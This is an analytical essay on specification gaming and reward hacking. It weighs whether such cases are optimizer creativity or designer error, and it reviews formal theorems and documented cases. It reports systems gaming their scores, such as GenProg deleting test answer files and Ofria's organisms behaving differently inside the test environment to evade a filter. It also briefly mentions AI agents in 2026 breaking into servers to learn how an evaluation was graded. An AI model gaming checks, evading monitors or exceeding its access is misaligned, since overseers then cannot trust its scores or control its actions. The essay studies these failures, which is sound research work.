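# Unintended Solutions in AI: Optimizer Creativity or Designer Error?

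## What the dispute is about

An unintended solution is a way of scoring well on a task that the task's designer did not mean to allow. Programs that search for high scores have produced such solutions for decades, and researchers have reported them in simulated evolution, game-playing software and, more recently, AI agents under evaluation. Some readers of these reports see ordinary bugs that a careful engineer would have caught. Others think designers regularly fail to foresee such solutions, and expect this to happen more often as the search programs improve.

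In one case, the collaborators themselves had a version of this argument. William Punch, of Michigan State University, was working with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, in the same family as the buckyball, a hollow cage of sixty carbon atoms. Punch's side supplied an evolutionary algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies them with random changes, and lets the best-scoring candidates leave the most copies. The physicists scored the candidates using a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms. Arrangements with lower energy under this model scored better.

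The search returned arrangements with very low energy, in which every carbon atom sat at the same point in space. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), the irritated physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" Punch's team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists patched the model so that atoms could no longer coincide, and the search ran again. The new results also had very low energy but broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

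Punch is one of the many co-authors of that collection, so the story comes from the people who ran the algorithm, and the physicists might tell it differently. The account names neither the energy model nor the second law, so it is hard to judge how visible either flaw was beforehand. Still, it is easy to see roughly how a respectable model could fail like this. The model computes an energy from a list of atomic positions, and the physicists had presumably vetted it on arrangements that carbon might plausibly take, where atoms stay apart. The formula also gives an energy for every other arrangement, and an algorithm that keeps whatever lowers the energy is not restricted to the vetted ones.

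### The terms

The evolutionary algorithm was the *optimizer*, a term for any process that searches for high-scoring solutions, including a training procedure or an AI agent working on a task. The *specification* is everything that determines what earns reward in practice: the score, the tests, the simulator and the stated rules. The *intended objective* is what the designer wanted, whether or not the specification captures it. Punch's collaborators wanted a carbon structure that could exist, but they specified a low output from their energy model. The *loophole* was the gap between the two that the search used, in this case the low energy that the model assigned to atoms stacked on one point.

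*Specification gaming* means satisfying the specification without achieving the intended objective. Much of the literature calls it "reward hacking". The definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, which also counts the training environment as part of the specification. The carbon model was both "the goal" and "the world", and the optimizer received only scores from it, so this broad definition avoids a pointless argument over which it was.

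A solution can be surprising without being a case of gaming. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts, but it helped to win the game, which was what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues put such moves on the same spectrum as the undesirable tricks, and admit they have no objective way of dividing it.

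Designers can make a *design error*, which is choosing the wrong score, or an *implementation error*, which is building the right score incorrectly. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s, ran into both. He scored creatures on their average speed over the ground, hoping for walkers, and got tall rigid bodies that fell over. That was a design error, since falling is a real way of moving fast. When he wanted jumpers, an implementation error in the collision code let some creatures shoot into the air by knocking two of their own corners together. Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the DeepMind post, has drawn much the same distinction, calling the two *reward gaming* and *reward tampering*, although the post itself uses "tampering" more narrowly, for an agent's interference with the stored or physical form of its objective.

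The carbon search is hard to classify under this distinction. Energy was a sensible thing to minimise, and the model computed it wrongly for absurd inputs, which looks like an implementation error. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless file the case under badly chosen scores, because experts don't design scores to rule out possibilities that seem too ridiculous to need excluding. Each team could therefore point to a real fault, and their exchange of questions was partly a disagreement about whose job it had been to rule out the absurd inputs.

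### Three claims inside the sceptical reading

The sceptical reading tends to arrive as one thought: somebody made a mistake. It contains three claims, and they don't stand or fall together.

- (a) Every case contains an identifiable designer error.
- (b) A careful engineer would have caught the error beforehand.
- (c) The cases are therefore poor evidence about stronger systems.

Claim (a) is easy to grant. In the carbon search, someone had built or chosen a model that gave the wrong answer for coincident atoms. It is hard to imagine a case that would refute (a), because if an optimizer satisfies the specification and the designer is still unhappy, the specification must have differed from what the designer wanted. The claim therefore carries little information, since it identifies where the fault lay but not how hard the fault was to avoid.

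Whether (b) holds depends mostly on the word "beforehand". People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Catching an error beforehand can also mean two things: expecting that *some* loophole will turn up, or identifying the specific loophole before the optimizer finds it. After the first carbon run, the physicists had every reason to expect another loophole, because their model had just failed on an input nobody had considered. They patched that failure, but the next one had a different source.

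Claim (b) alone does not establish (c). Even if careful engineers catch the errors that today's optimizers would exploit, their checks cover only the solutions they can imagine, and a stronger optimizer may reach others. ("Stronger" covers general capability, the amount of training on the score, and the length of the search, which may have different effects.) Someone could also reject (b) and still hold (c), on the grounds that testing will expose unforeseen loopholes before they do any damage. Several of the best-known sceptics are closer to this position than to (b).

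### Who holds what

Krakovna and colleagues state the opposing view most plainly, that the same episode is both optimizer creativity and designer error. They concede that specification gaming comes from a misspecified task and not from a flaw in the learning algorithm. But they add that for someone who builds algorithms, it is even a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to do what it was told.

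They argue against (b) by pointing to assumptions that designers make unconsciously. In one example, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are trivial once written out, but it is easy to miss one. They expect more such omissions as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

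They argue against (c) by considering how algorithms search. If a specification is slightly wrong, a poor algorithm may never find the intricate solution that exploits the flaw, and so may end up close to what the designer wanted, while a very good algorithm may find it. The same small error would then do more damage under the better optimizer, and designers would have to write more accurate specifications just to get equally good results. They say only that this "might" happen and give no measurements, but they identify a mechanism that someone could test.

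Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, goes further in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that mostly debunks a popular cautionary tale about neural networks, so he does not accept such stories uncritically. He argues that other faults in a learning system make it slower or worse at its job, but when the reward is wrong, a better algorithm is more useless or more dangerous, possibly with little warning, and no amount of extra data helps. He thinks the loopholes look obvious "only in hindsight", because common sense hides them from us and an optimization process has no common sense. If he is right, (b) is weaker than it first appears. The physicists may never have thought to forbid two atoms from sharing a place because they knew so well that it was impossible, and more expertise of the same sort would not obviously have helped.

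The well-known sceptical texts rarely discuss these episodes. The sceptic often named first is Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which set off a public argument on Facebook, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and it has a button that disables the person, the optimal plan includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. He compared such safeguards to the brakes we fit to cars because cars would be lethal without them.

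LeCun was describing a hypothetical machine, so although this sounds like (b), he was not claiming that a careful engineer would have foreseen any of the loopholes on record. Later in the thread he granted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and concluded that designers must be able to update objectives when bad effects emerge. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks and later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that a capable company had given a powerful system the wrong objective, while LeCun called it unremarkable because the company had noticed and fixed the problem. They agreed about what had happened but disagreed about whether correction will always come in time, which depends on how likely designers are to notice behaviour they did not foresee.

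LeCun discounted game-playing agents for a separate reason. He said that machines that invent new strategies for an objective existed in games and simple simulations, but learned far too inefficiently for the real world. That was a fair description in 2019, but it no longer holds for agents such as the OpenAI ones that broke into a company's servers in July 2026 to learn how an evaluation graded them.

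The psychologist Steven Pinker also writes about imagined futures. In *We're told to fear robots* (2018), published in Popular Science, he calls the stories of an all-powerful machine that takes a goal too literally "self-refuting", because they require people clever enough to build such a machine and foolish enough to give it control without testing it. He says real engineers develop technology in increments, test it before use and keep adjusting it for safety. In an earlier contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he bases the same confidence on slow progress, which would leave ample time for fail-safe precautions. Pinker adds that a truly intelligent system would understand what its users meant. That is a reasonable point about spoken commands, but it does not apply to the carbon search, where the optimizer received a number, with no meaning to understand.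 A system that did understand an intention might still not act on it if the score rewarded something else.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss "amusing examples from game agents", including a boat-racing program that circled forever to hit the same targets instead of finishing the course. They accept that training an agent on one objective over a long period is notorious for producing such behavior, and that specifying exactly what one wants is a surprisingly large part of any software project. They therefore argue for (c) without relying on (b). In open-ended settings, they argue, such agents would be more ineffective than dangerous, and a system that took instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with major ones. For example, a robot that robbed a shop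 because someone had asked it to get paperclips quickly would be shut down and redesigned.

I find this the most serious of the sceptical arguments, in that it survives the loss of (b).

Its weak point is testing, because a test is itself a specification, and an optimizer that has trained against the test or can recognise it may pass by exploiting a loophole. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem to be handled in development and throughout deployment.

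By September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had moderated their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* they report that cybersecurity practitioners blame the recent break-ins by AI agents on missing basic precautions. Of all the claims made in the dispute about real events, this is the closest to (b). Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But they say these methods won't be enough for more capable agents and that developers must invest heavily in better ones, which gives up a good part of (c).

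### What would tell the readings apart

The most direct way to check (b) is to give engineers a specification before any optimizer has run on it and ask them to name the loopholes. If careful engineers name the ones that later turn up, (b) is right. A general warning that something will go wrong would not be enough, though it would support LeCun's case for fitting brakes.

It also matters whether patches work. If the problem is an ordinary bug, a repair or two should fix the specification. If loopholes are plentiful, the optimizer will find another after each repair. The carbon search failed again after one patch, but the physicists then left, so nobody knows what a third model would have produced. After Sims patched the exploits in his simulator, his creatures evolved legitimate ways of moving.

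Neither outcome shows how often competent designers get a specification wrong. Estimating that rate requires knowing how many projects or runs the reported cases came from. Published collections of striking stories don't give this total, and specifications that work as intended are rarely interesting enough to include. A better approach is to give many competent designers the same task and count the errors.

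Testing claim (c) requires a different comparison, in which the specification stays fixed and only the optimizer changes. A test hidden from the optimizer can then show whether a higher score still reflects the intended objective. If the opposing view is right, stronger optimizers should more often raise the score without serving that objective. Lehman and colleagues describe an unplanned comparison close to this one. A non-evolutionary optimization method had produced two families of lens designs that seemed likely to be the best possible. An evolutionary algorithm then beat them by a factor of two with a design that met the formal specification but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. Because the methods differed in kind as well as in the scores they reached, the comparison cannot show that optimizer strength caused the unintended result.

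## What definitions and theory can settle

Definitions and mathematical proofs do little to settle this dispute. A definition of "creative" lets us check whether stacked carbon atoms meet it, but it has no bearing on who was at fault. A proof that every score has loopholes would mean that no engineer could have avoided them. The existing proofs establish less than their summaries suggest.

### Is an unintended solution creative?

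Lehman and colleagues adopt what they call the standard definition of creativity, which is inventing something both original and effective. They acknowledge that other definitions exist but choose this one to avoid a "semantic and philosophical quagmire." Whether a solution is effective, however, depends on the goal it is judged against. Stacking the carbon atoms was very effective at lowering the energy model's output, but useless to anyone who wanted a new material. Every unintended solution is effective by the specification, because scoring well is part of what makes it one, but every case of specification gaming fails to meet the intended objective.

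Originality also depends on whom an idea is new to. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the mind that has them from ideas that nobody has had before. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, produced both kinds. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a sequel to the Lehman collection, quotes an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind describes the program's forty days of training. The program first arrived at corner patterns that were new to it but that human players had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them for patterns that were new to everyone, which top players now study.

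An unintended solution usually passes the weaker test, which is being new to the system that finds it. An evolutionary algorithm that starts from random candidates has no earlier solutions to repeat. Historical novelty is harder to achieve, because another laboratory may have reported the same loophole years earlier. A language model that copies a trick from its training data fails both tests. Surprising the designer is not quite the same as either kind of novelty, since she may be surprised by a trick that all her colleagues know.

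Some accounts of creativity also require an agent who acts on purpose. On these accounts, a river that carves a beautiful canyon has made something original and valuable but has not been creative. Evolutionary algorithms would not count as creative either, and Lehman and colleagues concede that evolution lacks the foresight and intention of human creativity. An AI agent that writes out a plan to edit its own grader is a harder case. Whether it counts as creative depends on whether such planning amounts to intention, which we cannot determine by studying the loophole.

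Whichever account is right, "creative" describes a solution or the process behind it, while "designer error" describes a specification, so a case can involve either or both. Move 37 was creative, and nobody had made a mistake in specifying Go. If a programmer types a minus sign instead of a plus and the optimizer returns the worst possible design, there is an error but little creativity. On the standard definition, with "effective" read as high-scoring, the carbon result was creative and also exposed an error. So a sceptic who finds a designer error in every case has not shown that the optimizers were uncreative, and the creativity of a solution does not show that the error was excusable.

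### Could anyone have predicted the outcome?

Lehman and colleagues also cite a well-known result from computer science, that for many programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them. This is a sound reply to the specific claim that an algorithm cannot surprise the person who wrote it because it only follows instructions.

The theorem does little to excuse a designer. It rules out a single method that correctly answers questions about behavior for every program, but people can, and often do, answer them for particular programs. If a payroll program paid everyone twice in leap years, its programmer could cite the same theorem, and we would still call the double payment a bug. Since the argument applies to ordinary bugs too, we can't use it to decide whether a given episode was a bug.

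Predicting what a search will return is also different from noticing a flaw in what it searches. Nobody could have predicted which arrangement of carbon atoms would win, but somebody could have found the flaw in the energy model without running a search, by entering two atoms at zero distance and reading the result. The theorem is about prediction, so it doesn't settle whether a careful engineer would have caught the error. Lehman and colleagues say they have no formal proof that digital evolution generates surprise, and rely on their anecdotes to show that it often does.

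### How long does a search need to find a loophole?

A short calculation gives stronger support to the view that foresight regularly fails. Suppose a fraction p of all candidate solutions use a loophole, and someone draws n candidates independently at random. The probability that one candidate does not use the loophole is 1 − p, and the probability that none of the n candidates use it is (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one does is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

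| Candidates drawn | If 1 in 10,000 uses a loophole | If 1 in 1,000,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost exactly 100% | 63% |

In the middle column, a designer who checks 50 candidates will almost certainly find no loophole, while an optimizer that tries 100,000 almost certainly will. The designer need not have been careless, since she checked far fewer candidates. The right-hand column shows what happens after repairs leave only the rarer loopholes. An optimizer with 100,000 tries now usually misses them, but one with a million probably won't.

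These assumptions are crude, though, and correcting them can favour either side. Reviewers don't choose what to check at random. A good engineer tries zeros, negative numbers and absurdly large values, because faults are common there, and one such test might have exposed the fault in the carbon model. But people can also overlook an entire class of solutions. If common sense keeps us from considering that class, as Gwern Branwen argued, then checking 50,000 candidates is no better than checking 50, because none of them will come from it.

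Optimizers don't draw independently either. An evolutionary algorithm builds on its earlier successes, so if every small step towards the loophole raises the score, it will get there much sooner than the table suggests. It may never get there if the loophole lies beyond a stretch of low-scoring candidates. Sampling many answers from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score is probably the closest thing to independent draws.

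The most important assumption in the dispute is that an optimizer will exploit any loophole it finds. It may instead discard the loophole, because it keeps a solution only if that solution outscores the alternatives. Suppose a programming task has ten tests, and the loophole is to write the expected answers directly into the program. A programmer who can pass only six tests honestly scores higher by cheating, but one who can pass all ten gains nothing from it. In this case, greater capability reduces gaming even though nobody has fixed the tests. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in gaming as models get larger, though not to zero.

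This only works if honest solutions can reach the top score. Suppose instead that the score is a program's running time and the loophole stops the clock. No honest program finishes in zero seconds, so the cheat wins however good the programmer is, and a more capable programmer may be more likely to find it. Capability therefore has two opposite effects, and which is larger depends on the task.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a theorem about a similar trade-off. It describes how the true reward, meaning the value by the designer's own standards, changes as an imperfect score is optimized more strongly. Under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once, at a "sweet spot" after which further optimization does harm. More optimization could therefore keep helping indefinitely, and a designer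 cannot tell from the theorem alone which case applies.

### When is a score impossible to game?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the phenomenon. They compare the true reward with a proxy, the reward that the designer wrote down. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each situation. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and *unhackable* if no switch can do this.

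"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete, but it never ranks two outcomes in the wrong order. A proxy that rewards only the attic can do so, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are together worth twice as much. Roughly, leaving details out is harmless as long as all the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains.

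Getting the weights slightly wrong can be harmless too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that scores each room as 1 is still safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy fails, because it gives a higher score to cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, than to cleaning the kitchen alone. The proxy is the same in both cases, so whether it is an error depends on how much the designer values a clean kitchen.

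The main theorem is much more restrictive. When policies can vary continuously, for instance by taking each action with any probability, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score.

The simplest version of the proof applies to a robot that can toss a weighted coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Take a policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both, and use the coin to choose between them. Under either reward, we can weight the coin so that this mixed policy has the same value as any given third policy. If the two rewards required different weightings, a weighting halfway between them would make the mixed policy better than the third by one reward and worse by the other. This would contradict our assumption, so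 the weightings must always match, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to robots without such memory. The result also holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, so requiring good performance does not help.

When there are only finitely many policies to choose from, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition that the original statement of the theorem left out.) But a designer who cannot write down the true reward may have no way to recognise such a proxy.

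These results show that an imperfect proxy almost always misranks some pair of policies, but not that designers cannot avoid error. An optimizer may never encounter the misranked pair, or the difference between the two policies may be tiny. The proxy may even be undervaluing a policy that turns out to be a pleasant surprise. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing score that ignores climate change counts as hackable because a robot could solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, although this is very unlikely. They call their definition "arguably too strict", say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and note that people had so far usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care.

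The impossibility does not hold under a different definition. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does. A designer can hope to prevent that. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward functions are not hackable in this sense. When someone says that gaming is mathematically inevitable, it is therefore worth asking which definition they mean.

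The specification often includes a simulator as well as a score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the strict result to simulators. If policies can vary continuously, a simulator that doesn't rate them all equal, and whose ranking differs from the real one, must reverse the order of some pair. This is still only a claim about possibility, but the paper also gives a bound on the size of the misranking. The bound grows with the simulator's prediction error and with the square of the planning horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead the reward counts.

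For example, suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities are off by at most 0.001 at any step. If two policies rank in opposite orders in the simulator and in reality over 10 steps, the gap between their total scores must be about 0.1 or less in at least one of the two rankings, on a scale that runs to 10. Over 100 steps, that bound rises to about 10 out of 100. The actual misranking may be much smaller. But a designer who can measure her simulator's error could use this bound to decide how far ahead an optimizer may safely plan in it, which is more useful than knowing only that some flaw exists.

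### What happens when an objective leaves something out?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a conclusion about actual losses using a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A robot pursues a fixed proxy that includes only some of those attributes, and it keeps raising its score on that proxy as long as it can. Because resources are limited, more of one attribute eventually means less of another.

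If this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum, because the robot can trade whatever remains of it for more of a mentioned one. The paper's example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. The true value is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100.

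Suppose diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and revenue and engagement at 1 each, for a total of 16. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. A designer who checked at that point would have seen only improvement. But the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, so the optimizer keeps moving resources towards them. If no attribute can fall below zero and the proxy weights its two attributes equally, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and the others at zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

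Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the unmentioned attributes can fall far enough and no gain elsewhere can make up for an unlimited fall in one of them. If the attributes can't fall as far, as in the arithmetic above, the loss is limited.

The theorem therefore shows that harm follows if the objective is incomplete and fixed, resources are scarce, and the optimizer never stops. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the objective is incomplete because, they argue, nobody could list everything people care about. That is plausible for community well-being but less so for stacking a red block on a blue one. They also show that if the person updates the proxy at regular intervals, the robot can produce value even under adversarial assumptions. So the paper supports the worry about objectives that nobody revisits, as well as a remedy close to the one that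 Yann LeCun, a sceptic, recommended.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that reward outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them. To avoid the error, a designer would have to supply enough information about the true preferences to make such an objective safe, and the paper measures this amount in bits. The number of bits is impractically large if the agent is capable enough and nearly all possible outcomes are worth far less to the designer than the present state of affairs.

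One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that runs the software of an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would hardly get any change accepted, so it would need considerable skill to do real harm. Their result comes closer than the others to showing that error is unavoidable, but it assumes an idealised agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for its objective. They agree that most reward hacking reported so far was benign and that designers could typically fix it by changing the objective. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable outcomes.

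### Is gaming an equilibrium?

The boldest claim comes from Wang and Huang (2026), who call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug" in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Yao and colleagues cite the paper as having proved this. If it had, the sceptical reading would be much harder to defend.

Wang and Huang adapt a model from economics in which employees neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. An AI system's work has N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The system has a limited amount of effort, with diminishing returns on each dimension. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's objective, which the system has partly internalised. Only the internalised objective affects effort on unmeasured dimensions. Wang and Huang prove that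 the system puts too little effort, or at best the ideal amount, into these dimensions, and that the overall result is worse than it could have been.

The proof works, but much of its conclusion is already in the assumptions that K is smaller than N and λ is greater than zero. Wang and Huang list cases where the model does not apply, including evaluation that covers every dimension, which they consider possible in formal verification but unrealistic for general AI. Their defence of the assumptions for complex tasks is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the assumptions held for the carbon physicists, who wanted something fairly specific.

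The loss may also be very small. Suppose two dimensions are equally important but only one is measured, quality grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluation weights the measured dimension correctly. The ideal is an even split of effort. With λ at 0.5, the system puts 80% of its effort into the measured dimension, and the result is about 5% worse than the ideal. With λ at 0.1, the split is roughly 55 to 45, and the loss is about 0.14%. Both are equilibria in the sense of the theorem, but few designers would worry about the second.

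*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, distinguishes between neglect of unmeasured qualities, exploitation of tests, and manipulation of the environment in which a test runs, and warns against pooling them. Wang and Huang's theorem proves that neglect occurs, but not that a system will exploit any particular loophole. The stacked carbon atoms were not a result of divided effort, because the energy model did measure them, but incorrectly.

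"Not correctable" is also misleading because, in the model, a designer can always reduce the loss by training the system to internalise more of what she wants, although the model's assumptions prevent her from eliminating it. Adding a neglected dimension to the evaluation can help too, but it can backfire when most dimensions remain unmeasured, because the system then diverts effort from them to the new one.

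Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as AI agents gain tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred tools form 4,950, so if a fixed share of these pairs creates new ways for work to go wrong, evaluators with ordinary budgets will cover a shrinking fraction of them. This is convincing, but their main theorem does not establish their further conclusion that distortion grows as coverage shrinks.

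In the square-root example, extended to many equally important dimensions with λ at 0.5, the loss peaks at just under 6%, when the evaluation covers about a third of the dimensions. The loss falls towards zero as coverage does, because the system then has almost no score to gain and divides its effort according to the preferences it has internalised. Anyone who rejects this as a description of real AI agents is also rejecting the model.

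Wang and Huang describe their most striking claims about stronger systems as conjectures. They suggest that beyond some level of capability, an agent will start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that the designer may then be worse off with a more capable agent. To reach these claims, they also assume that evaluation covers no more, and perhaps less, as agents become more capable. Only measurements on real systems can show whether this assumption holds.

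## The documented cases, examined one by one

The theorems don't show how hard the recorded loopholes were to foresee. To find out, we can ask the same questions about each case. What did the designer overlook? Would a routine check have exposed it? Did anyone already know of the flaw? Did the first patch hold? A routine check is one an engineer might run on any program, such as feeding it empty or extreme inputs, shuffling its data or watching its output. Answers about routine checks are the least reliable, because whoever gives them already knows where the loophole was.

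### Loopholes that an ordinary check would have exposed

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill as it learns a new one. They evolved simulated agents that met edible and poisonous objects and received a reward or a punishment for eating them. In every generation the researchers randomly changed which objects were edible, so that each agent would have to learn this during its lifetime. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. As Lehman and colleagues explain, food and poison always alternated, so an agent could do well by eating every second item without looking at any of them.

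Randomizing the order fixed the problem. This case strongly supports the sceptic, since psychologists routinely shuffle the order of their stimuli, and a control agent with its sensors switched off would have scored suspiciously well. The researchers had taken some care to prevent shortcuts, though. They had already removed one by changing which objects were edible, but they overlooked the one created by the order.

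GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs, evolves changes to the code and scores each version by how many tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a buggy sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. The tests didn't check whether the output contained the same numbers as the input, which the standard definition of sorting also requires. Anyone who had run the tests on a program that returned an empty list would have seen the gap.

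Other projects with GenProg exposed different loopholes. One compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. A candidate deleted the files, and the test function then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its competitors. Another project limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Lehman and colleagues attribute such results to people writing tests with human programmers in mind. A human programmer is unlikely to submit a sorting program that returns nothing, so before testers used an optimizer, they had little reason to guard against one.

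In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to that cable. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the physics simulator. The controllers were creating forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. Zero force puts no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so the score was perfect. (Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity. Rolling over to zero is how fixed-size integers behave, so the account probably leaves out some detail.)

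Overflow was already a familiar bug in 1997, and one trial with an extremely high brake pressure might have exposed this instance. Feldt took the episode as a lesson about testing. He later proposed using evolution to find software bugs, and his papers are early works in the field now called search-based software engineering.

Feldt investigated because the scores were too good for such a hard problem. Babak Hodjat was also suspicious of an evolved solution to a multiplexer problem, in which a program must forward the right one of several signals. The solution seemed to have too few rules to work. Hodjat's team tested it on every possible case, expecting to expose a bug in the scoring, but it passed them all. It relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules, which was legitimate. An implausibly good score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that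 something is wrong.

### Corrections that the optimizer got past

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete with one another. The system rewarded organisms for performing certain computational tasks by running them faster, which let them copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, and faster copying would have confused the results. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

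Copying rates in the main population stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria realised that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying themselves, so the test never registered their improvements.

He then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn from the same distribution as in the main population. This helped, but the copying rates kept rising. Organisms now performed the advantageous tasks only some of the time, at random. A mutant that performed a task half the time had an even chance of not performing it during the test, and if it passed, its descendants could benefit from the task later. Such a filter is weak against a large population. If the same useful mutation arises five times, and each mutant has an even chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is about 97%. He finally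 solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The fixed inputs were a fault that a good reviewer might have caught. The next loophole is much harder to blame on anyone. Ofria had followed standard advice by making the test match the conditions of use. It still failed because he ran it on each mutant only once, while the mutant's descendants went on benefiting for generations. He discovered both problems himself because he was also watching the copying rates in the main population. That supports sceptics such as LeCun, who rely on noticing and correcting problems, more than those who say a careful engineer would have foreseen them.

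Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Many of the resulting creatures were around 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally the search produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was already high. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would score almost nothing.

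In the next runs, some very tall creatures improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. Each was a long thin pole with a few big blocks at the top. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were somersaulting rather than jumping. Each one kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung high into the air.

Krcah acted as a careful engineer should. He diagnosed the fault and replaced the score with one that excluded it, and the new score was a reasonable measure of jumping. But he was building on the work of Karl Sims, whose creatures had grown tall and gained speed by falling over. Someone who remembered those creatures might have imagined Krcah's tower toppling and noticed where its foot would go, although nobody had seen the trick used against this score. Lehman and colleagues don't report whether a third score did better.

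### The second Q\*bert bug

In the video game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each, while enemies give chase. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, applied a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s to eight Atari games, including Q\*bert. Their agents found two ways of scoring in Q\*bert without playing it properly.

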